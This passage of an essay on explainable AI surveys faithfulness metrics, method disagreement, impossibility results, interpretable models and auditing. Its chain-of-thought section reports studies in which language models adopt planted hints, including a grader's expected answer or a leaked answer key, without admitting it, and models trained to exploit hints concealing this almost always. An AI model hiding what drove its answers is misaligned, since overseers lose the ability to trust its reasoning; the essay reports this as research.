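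Haufe and colleagues cite findings that different faithfulness metrics rank explanation methods differently, and that developers could make their own method look good by choosing a metric that favours it. A claim that one method is "more faithful" than another therefore means little unless the test and its replacement values are stated.

### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs, but did not expect the scores to match.

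The researchers turned these concerns into measures of agreement. Suppose one method ranks salary (+), balance (+) and age (−) as the top three features behind a loan decision, and another ranks balance (+), salary (+) and age (+):

| Measure | What has to match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | the feature is in both top threes | 3 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | the feature and its sign | 2 of 3 |
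| Rank agreement | the feature and its position | 1 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | the feature, its sign and its position | 0 of 3 |

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" (Krishna et al., 2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for at least some defendants. The methods' lists of the top five features overlapped more, but the data had only seven features, so any two such lists must share at least three. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

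On photographs, the methods agreed more when they scored superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels, than when they scored single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP's rankings of superpixels had a correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, was only 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may be wrong in different ways. But their results also support the explanation that methods can disagree without being wrong, because they measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed well with gradient times input, but the two pairs agreed little with each other. Gradients measure how fast the prediction changes as the input changes,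 whereas the second pair also takes the size of the input into account.

Even a formula as simple as the lender's salary + 5 × balance, from the section on counterfactuals, produces this kind of disagreement. For an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $10,000, the gradient ranks balance first, because an extra dollar of balance adds five times as much to the total as an extra dollar of salary. Gradient times input ranks salary first, because salary contributes 75,000 and balance contributes 50,000. Both rankings are correct, so disagreement alone does not show that either method is unfaithful.

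Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to about 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When explanations conflicted, participants chose Kernel SHAP about two thirds of the time. The best way to choose is to start with what one wants to know, but few participants seem to have done this.

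*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods give similar explanations of it. This may reduce confusion, but it produces a different model, and similar explanations can still be misleading. It also doesn't help an auditor who must assess a model already in use.

Even a single method may rank features differently when developers retrain a model. The school models f and g, for example, fit the same data, but marginal Shapley values rank funding first for f and income first for g. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if features are strongly related, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof takes four lines and has been checked with Lean, a program for verifying proofs. A ranking that is faithful to both f and g has to change from one to the other, so it isn't stable. One solution is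 to give up completeness and report that the order of funding and income is undetermined.

### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, show how a company could exploit the unrealistic inputs in LIME and Kernel SHAP to hide discrimination from a regulator who can query its model but not inspect it:

1. The company starts with a biased classifier, for example one that labels every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk.
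2. It makes altered copies of real cases, in the way LIME or SHAP would.
3. It trains a detector to distinguish the real cases from the altered ones.
4. It builds a combined model that uses the biased classifier if the detector finds a case real, and a harmless classifier otherwise.

Real defendants get the biased classifier's decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly query the harmless one. Slack and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, data about crime in 1,994 US communities, and the German credit data, using an ordinary random forest with 100 trees as the detector. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important in any test case, although the biased classifiers used nothing else.

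The scores may accurately summarise how the combined model treats the altered inputs, but the regulator wrongly assumes that it treats real people the same way. The attacks on partial dependence plots and feature visualisations described earlier exploit the same weakness.

A simple table of decisions by race would have exposed these particular models, because it would show that they labelled every African American defendant, and nobody else, high-risk. Subtler discrimination is harder to see in such a table, because groups can have different outcomes for legitimate reasons. But the attack shows that LIME or SHAP scores with no sign of discrimination can't rule it out when the model's owner has a reason to hide it.

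### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

People often misread attribution scores, even for a model that was not designed to deceive. A positive score for income does not guarantee that a slightly higher income would raise the prediction, and a score of zero does not guarantee that income makes no difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a large class of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

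The theorem has several conditions:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline.
- The method is also linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The feature is continuous, and some of the baseline values lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
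- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

Suppose a user wants to tell from the score alone whether a model's prediction rises or falls with income near a certain applicant. Any rule she uses has a lowest probability of being correct across all models whose prediction rises, and another across all models whose prediction falls. By the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1. A coin toss also achieves 1, with a probability of one half in each case.

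An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose the applicant's income is 1 and the baseline income is 0. Completeness alone fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Suppose also that two models both predict 1 at an income of 1, but one is rising near that point and the other is falling. If both models also predict 1 at the baseline, both scores are 0. If both predict 0 at the baseline, both scores are 1. The score depends on the prediction at the distant baseline, so it gives no information about the slope near the applicant.

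This is a worst-case result, and real networks might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then checked whether the scores could predict if the output would rise or fall and if it would change much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. On simple tabular data, LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad could do better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing, but the features were single pixels, which usually have very little effect.

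The scores are still correct as comparisons with the baseline, but they are a poor guide to how the prediction changes near one case. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different values of the feature. An applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help can learn more from a curve of the model's predictions for them at different incomes than from a SHAP score.

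### A score for a feature unrelated to the target

A score can also be correct about the model and misleading about the world. Suppose we want to predict z, which is 1 for patients with a disease and −1 for everyone else. One instrument measures z plus some background disturbance d, and another measures only the disturbance:

x₁ = z + d, x₂ = d

If d is unrelated to z, x₂ contains no information about who is ill. The best model is still x₁ − x₂, because subtracting the disturbance leaves exactly z. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor, a feature that improves the prediction only by removing noise from another feature.

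A patient with z = 1 and d = 3 has x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. If both features average zero, their marginal Shapley values are 4 and −3. Sick and healthy people have the same x₂ on average, but the negative Shapley value might lead a doctor to conclude that a high x₂ is evidence against the disease.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a more general version of this example. Gradients and partial dependence plots both indicate an effect of the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among the other methods with the same problem.

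Deletion tests do not show whether x₂ has anything to do with the disease. If we set x₂ to zero in the example, the prediction becomes z + d and the mean squared error rises from zero to the variance of d, so an explanation that gives x₂ a high score passes the test. That is reasonable if the test is about the model, because the model needs x₂.

Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. Pattern, an older method of Haufe's, meets this condition here because it measures how each feature varies with the model's output. The output is z, which does not vary with x₂, so x₂ scores zero. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) applied the same standard to synthetic data and found that many popular methods did poorly.

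Whether this is the right standard depends on the question. Changing x₂ alone in the model's input changes the prediction, and an explanation that leaves out x₂ would hide this. If the disturbance changes in the world, x₁ and x₂ change together and the prediction stays the same. The standard suits people who want to learn about the disease, but it would penalise a method for correctly reporting that the model uses x₂.

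Suppressors are a practical problem for audits. Haufe and colleagues describe a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may use sex to predict who will do the job well, or to remove differences between men and women from some other measurement. Both uses produce a non-zero score, so an auditor cannot tell which is happening without knowing how the features arise.

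### Do language models mention what changed their answers?

Language models can write their own explanations. Many now produce a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem step by step before answering. These explanations are usually plausible, because the models have learned to write like people, but they may not describe how the models reached their answers.

Researchers usually test this by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the following procedure:

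1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges that it relied on the hint.

If the model switches to the hinted answer and justifies it without mentioning the professor, its explanation omits what caused the switch. The design is attractive because the researchers know a cause of the answer without looking inside the model.

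In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models acknowledge using hints placed in their prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. After further training that rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

Young tested 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The share of these cases in which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model made little difference, but the kind of hint mattered a lot:

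| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

(The sixth kind only changed the order of the options, so there was no text to acknowledge.)

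Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, but this does not show that models have become more honest since 2025. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model could explain the gap. The measured rate also depends on the judge. Young's main judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, put the overall rate at 69.7%, while a combination of keyword matching and three other language models put it at 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh out of twelve models when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and first under the combined method.

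A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are all that most users read. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as systematic suppression. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, users who read only the answer usually don't learn about the hint.

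Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They studied three small models whose chains of thought failed the hint test at least 80% of the time. When they replaced each failed chain of thought with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings. In those cases, the chain of thought had contributed to the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

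When the models explained the same answer 16 times, the chance that at least one explanation mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made hardly any difference for less obvious hints.

The distinction is fair, but it does little to help someone who reads only one explanation. If each attempt has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts is about 89%, yet most of the explanations still leave it out. An omission also matters more when the missing fact decided the answer. A loan officer who attributes a refusal to the applicant's savings, when a colleague's remark decided it, has given a misleading explanation as well as an incomplete one.

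A model can pass the hint test by acknowledging the hint and still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning. Planted hints also do not show how often unfaithful reasoning occurs in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it without planting hints, for example by checking whether models gave the same answer to questions that contradict each other and justified each answer differently. It still found unfaithful reasoning, although models trained to reason at length generally did better.

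### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Researchers can test whether explanations help by comparing people who see only a model's prediction with people who also see an explanation. They also need to measure how well the people and the model each do alone, because people who do worse with the model's help than the model does alone would be better off following its predictions.

Measuring trust or agreement is not enough. Suppose a model gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right, and that explanations make people more willing to follow all of them:

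| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right decisions overall | 80 | 80 |

People now follow 92 recommendations instead of 84, and might well report more trust, but their decisions are no better, because they accept four more of the model's mistakes while avoiding four of their own.

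In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that people accepted an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, according to Haufe and colleagues, who add that a growing number of studies find no link between providing explanations and how well people and AI systems perform together. Krishna and colleagues cite another 2021 study, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which found that models designed to be easy to understand can make people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes.

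Explanations can still help, as the earlier studies of the wolf classifier and the StarCraft II game show. With the wolf classifier, the fault was visible in the explanation because anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf. A list of scores for a loan application rarely makes it this easy to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

A study's design also limits what it can show. Participants who judge apartments or films for a small payment may behave differently from doctors who are responsible for patients. If a model is much more accurate than its users, they usually do best by following it, so an explanation can do little to improve their decisions.

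### How often researchers test with people

Most papers on explainable AI never reach this stage. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, searched a large database for papers on the subject and found 18,254. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested an evaluation with people. After reading these, the researchers excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the rest had tested their explanations on people, or 0.7% of the total. (A press report, Bug's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, gives the number as 126.)

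The true share is probably a good deal higher. The researchers searched for phrases such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" and "user interview", but their published search terms do not include "user study", a very common name for this kind of research. They did not read the other 18,001 papers, so they would have missed any studies there that used a different name. The total may also include many papers that only apply an existing method, for example to find out which measurements a medical model relies on, without claiming to have invented a better explanation.

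Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten studies, the share would still be only 7%. They cite a smaller survey by Nauta and colleagues, which covered 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five included an evaluation with users. That figure is probably a better guide for papers that propose new methods, but even by that figure, most of them do not test whether anyone understands the result.

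The 128 evaluations also varied in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on only two or three experts. Many used students instead of the pilots, doctors or security specialists the explanations were meant for. Some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. Such tests measure plausibility at best, so even fewer papers show that an explanation is useful.

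## The case for and against explaining black boxes after training

Given how often explanations fail tests of faithfulness and usefulness, one response is to stop producing them, at least where a mistake can cost people their liberty or their health. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for this in three steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation can't match its black box everywhere. If it did, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box.
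2. An inherently interpretable model is often just as accurate.
3. High-stakes decisions should therefore rely on interpretable models, not on black boxes with explanations.

### Does every explanation have to be wrong?

The two-layer rent formula from the first section illustrates the first step. It multiplies out to a single short formula, which explains the original perfectly and can therefore replace it. Nobody can do this for a deep network, so a simple model that imitates one will get some cases wrong. If the simple model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, as in an example Rudin considers, a defendant can't tell whether her explanation is among the 10% that are wrong.

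An imitation that matches every prediction of a black box may still use different features, so it may not show how the black box works. COMPAS, the source of the reoffending data in earlier sections, is a commercial tool that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and claimed that they depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

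Rudin's first step is sound for surrogate models, which are what she means by "explanation", but it doesn't cover narrower statements. For the applicant who earns $75,000, "With a balance of $30,000, you would have got the loan" is exactly true of the lender's formula, salary + 5 × balance, but nobody could reconstruct the formula from it. Rudin would call many results of this kind summaries of predictions, and she objects that they leave out too much. In one of her examples, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a dog. But an incomplete statement can still answer the question someone asked.

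### Criminal risk and credit

Rudin's main evidence for the second step is a comparison between COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information, and a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
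- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the two have similar rates of false positives and false negatives. CORELS searches for the list that minimises the share of misclassified training cases plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if that reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but mathematical shortcuts rule out most of them. CORELS found the best list for these data in under a minute.

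Short lists also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes, which Rudin says sometimes determine bail decisions. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. A judge can also see at a glance that the list leaves out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves this out too, but many judges may not know it.

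However, COMPAS is a poor example of a complex black box, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin herself says it would apparently be interpretable if the company published it. Matching it therefore doesn't show that a four-line rule list can match a neural network. She cites other studies for that, in which interpretable and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well. She gives no accuracy figures for COMPAS or the rule list, so the comparison also doesn't show whether either is accurate enough to decide who stays in jail.

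The credit example is a fairer test. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes on FICO's data. Her team submitted an additive model that people could read as a whole, and won the FICO Recognition Prize.

Interpretability can improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid from messy repair tickets and cable records going back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But the power company's engineers could read the simple models and point out errors in the data, and correcting these led to significant improvements. This is Rudin's account of her own project, but the same thing could plausibly happen wherever the people who understand the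 data don't build the model.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin's explanation for these results is that a dataset usually allows many models of nearly equal accuracy. She calls them the Rashomon set, a name that goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman and the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(h) is the error of model h and L* is the lowest error that any model under consideration achieves, the set is

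{h : L(h) ≤ L* + ε}

where ε is the loss of accuracy that one is willing to accept.

In the school example, f = F − P², g = 2P − 1 and (F − 0.25)/1.75 all predict perfectly for every family that exists, so they belong to the set even if ε is zero. The last two are linear functions of a single feature. Rudin argues that a large set of accurate models will often contain a simple one, as this one does.

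In 2018 she only suspected that such large sets were common. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she says that she and her collaborators have since proved that, under very general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. She thinks this applies to loans, criminal risk and many problems in healthcare. Part of the reason is that a slightly better complex model is hard to recognise. If a model gets 70% of 1,000 test cases right, chance alone typically moves that figure by about 1.4 percentage points.

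The Rashomon set also changes what it means for a feature to be important. School funding matters in f but not in g, so explaining either model alone would mislead readers about whether a good model needs to use it. Rudin recommends checking which features matter in all good models, in some or in none. Developers can also search the set for a model that meets a fairness requirement.

However, two models that are each right 70% of the time can disagree on up to 60% of cases, if they never make the same mistake. Whether an applicant gets a loan may then depend on which of two equally accurate models the bank chose. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them, but they need to look carefully. In the school example, g is simpler than f, but its predictions will be wrong if a government changes school budgets. An expert can at least see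 that g ignores funding, which she could not see in a black box that had learned the same thing.

### Two proposals for regulators

Rudin doubts that companies will switch to interpretable models voluntarily, because a company can charge for every COMPAS score but not for a rule list that anyone can copy. She therefore suggests that the law should forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

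The ban would be hard to apply because someone must first find the interpretable model, which takes expertise and often a lot of computation. Rudin also accepts that too broad a ban could drive companies away from useful work. The reporting rule seems to me a better first step, since it would impose little burden and would show how often her second premise holds.

### Images and language

An interpretable image model can't be a short list of rules, because rules about individual pixels would make no sense. Rudin describes an alternative she helped to develop, neural networks with a prototype layer. During training, the layer selects parts of the training photographs as typical of a class, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network then compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and scores each class by a weighted sum of the similarities. The comparison is therefore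 part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a reader may still not know why two patches count as similar.

Rudin's paper has no comparable example for language, and her argument from noise is weaker there. Nobody can predict with certainty who will repay a loan, but a translation or a computer program can be right nearly every time. Added complexity can therefore improve a model's accuracy much more on language tasks.

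### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models are a compromise between a black box and a fully readable model. One part of the network predicts which concepts are present in an image, and a second part, usually a linear formula, predicts the class from the concept scores alone. MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* gives the example of a clinician who suggests "clustered brown dots" and "variegated pigmentation" as concepts for recognising melanoma.

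Developers can train both parts together. *Concept frustration* (2026) does so by minimising

L = L_task(y, ŷ) + λ · L_concept(c, ĉ)

The first term penalises wrong classifications. The second is the squared difference between the predicted concepts ĉ and the human labels c, and λ sets its weight.

The main problem is leakage, where the concept scores carry information their names don't convey. Suppose two species of bird both have blue wings, and the network scores "blue wings" as 1 for one species and 0.95 for the other. The lower score adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the concept loss, but it lets the final formula distinguish the species. A reader of the explanation sees "blue wings" for both and doesn't learn what the real difference was.

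Leakage can make the concepts meaningless. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that, with enough concepts, random words can give the same accuracy as concepts chosen by people or language models. The final layer reconstructs the network's original activations from the concept scores.

De Santis and colleagues, from MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, take the concepts from a network that has already learned the task:

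1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations to find its internal features.
2. Show a multimodal language model ten images that strongly activate a feature and ten that don't, and ask it to name the concept. It may not use the name of a class.
3. Have the same model mark whether the concept is present in about 1,000 images.
4. Train a new layer to predict the concepts from the original network's activations, and a linear classifier to predict the class from the concepts.

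To limit leakage, they adjust the classifier until, on average, five concepts account for at least 95% of the total contribution to a class score. (MIT News describes this as a limit of five concepts per prediction, but it is an average.) The resulting accuracies are:

| Images | Black box | New method | Best older method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 species of birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
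| Seven types of skin lesion | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 everyday classes (ImageNet) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The new method clearly improves on the older ones, but the black box still outperforms it on all three datasets. The gap is largest, at 6.6 percentage points, for the medical images, where errors matter most. Allowing more concepts narrows the gap but brings back leakage. On the bird photographs, real concepts were little better than random words once ten or more concepts contributed to a decision.

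The model is less accurate, but users can correct its decisions. In one case it wrongly diagnosed a basal cell carcinoma because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis, and a dermatologist could do this without knowing anything about neural networks.

The step from the image to the concepts remains a black box, as De Santis and colleagues acknowledge, so a concept may rest on a spurious pattern. The finished model is also a new classifier, even though it shares most of its layers with the original. A hospital loses some accuracy if it replaces the original with this model. If it uses the model only to explain the original, Rudin's first objection applies, because the model is an imperfect surrogate.

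### Verification instead of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues would give up post-hoc explanations for end users even where no interpretable model is available. They object to using such explanations to make people trust complex models, especially neural networks.

Critics of post-hoc explanations cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased model with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias, although the figure alone doesn't show that the explanations reduced accuracy further. Other research found that people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. Even a good heatmap may add nothing for a radiologist who has already found the lesion it highlights and is deciding whether to order a biopsy.

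They also argue that no explanation of a deep network can be both faithful and simple enough for its users to follow. This argument has the same gap as Rudin's first premise, because a narrow statement, such as a counterfactual about one loan, can be both simple and true.

In place of explanations, Afroogh and colleagues propose four lines of work:

- Interactive AI: experts in a field test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results, and certify it under agreed protocols.
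- AI epistemology: researchers develop scientific foundations for what people can learn from these systems.
- User-sensible AI: developers adapt systems to particular communities, with experts as intermediaries.
- Model-centred interpretability: specialists study how models work, without presenting the results as explanations of the world.

Some people compare AI to medicine. Doctors have safely used acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades based on clinical testing, although nobody fully understands how it works. Patients rely on the testing and on their doctors, and on this view users of AI could do the same.

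The comparison with drugs works best where the right answer eventually becomes known. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't fully verify those decisions. A drug also stays the same after its trial, whereas companies update their models and use them on new groups of people. All these systems need verification, but certification would not tell a refused applicant which of her data counted against her, an explanation that European law can require.

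Afroogh and colleagues don't expect causal methods to repair the field by themselves, because the conditions for causal claims are hard to meet in deep networks. But they think causal research raises the standard for an explanation, which should describe a relationship that persists when someone intervenes or conditions change. Karimi, who wants to rebuild explainable AI on causal models, is one of the paper's many co-authors.

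### Finding faults with imperfect explanations

Rudin's objection to explanations that are wrong one time in ten applies much more strongly to explanations given to a defendant than to those used by a developer. The defendant has only one explanation, while a developer who reads a hundred can notice a pattern even if ten are wrong, and can then test it directly.

Rudin's own paper gives the example of a network for analysing chest x-rays that had learned to respond to the word "portable" on the image, which indicates the type of x-ray machine, not the patient's condition. She writes that an interpretable model, or even an explained black box, would have exposed this. Afroogh and colleagues likewise accept that post-hoc tools are useful for debugging, and object mainly to calling their output explanations.

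An explanation that reveals no fault is weak evidence that there isn't one. People notice "portable" because it obviously has nothing to do with disease. But if a network responds to an imaging artefact that radiologists can't see, they may look at the highlighted region and assume that the network has found diseased tissue.

### Auditing with queries alone

An outside auditor often has only query access to a company's model, so model-agnostic methods may be the only ones available. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, ask whether such audits can work.

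One study simulates 2,000 job seekers. Experience increases with age, but at different rates for two gender groups, and more experience improves the chance of an interview. Age itself helps one group and harms the other. In one group 23% apply, compared with 63% in the other, and the hiring models learn only from people who applied.

One model uses only experience, so its partial dependence plot does not show gender's influence, even though gender affects experience and therefore who gets an interview. The curve also depends on whether the model learned from applicants or from all job seekers, which an auditor may have no way of knowing. A second model uses age, gender and experience. A single average curve for this model can hide differences that appear when the auditor draws a separate curve for each group.

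Hansen and Loftus conclude that their examples call into question any model-agnostic explanation in a black-box audit. That goes further than their evidence, since they examined only partial dependence plots and closely related methods, and left LIME and SHAP to future work. But most of the problems they describe would also affect other methods, because no method can recover facts about applicants that the model was never given.

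The auditor needs to know who applied, where the training data came from and how gender affects experience. Neither queries nor the model's weights would supply those facts, so regulators should demand data and documentation along with query access. With that information, queries can reveal a good deal. For example, causal dependence plots, which Hansen and Loftus themselves helped to develop, could show how gender affects the predictions of the model that uses only experience.

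Queries also have an advantage over documents because they show what the model does with an applicant, even if the company claims otherwise. This holds only if the company lets the auditor query the model it actually uses and she submits realistic applications, not altered cases like those that LIME and SHAP rely on.

### Systems with no interpretable equivalent

No known interpretable model can do what the leading language models do, so Rudin's proposed ban would not affect them. It applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well. For people who already use or supervise such systems, the practical choice is between a partial explanation and none. Partial explanations can still suggest experiments, such as suppressing the internal features for Texas to see whether a model stops answering "Austin".

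This defence covers only tasks that require a complex model. A bank that asks a language model to judge a table of incomes and debts is using a black box where a short formula may work just as well. If the loan application includes a letter, the bank could have the language model extract a few facts from it, such as whether the applicant has a permanent job, and pass these to a rule list. The applicant could then check each fact and dispute any that were wrong, even if nobody could explain how the model had extracted them.
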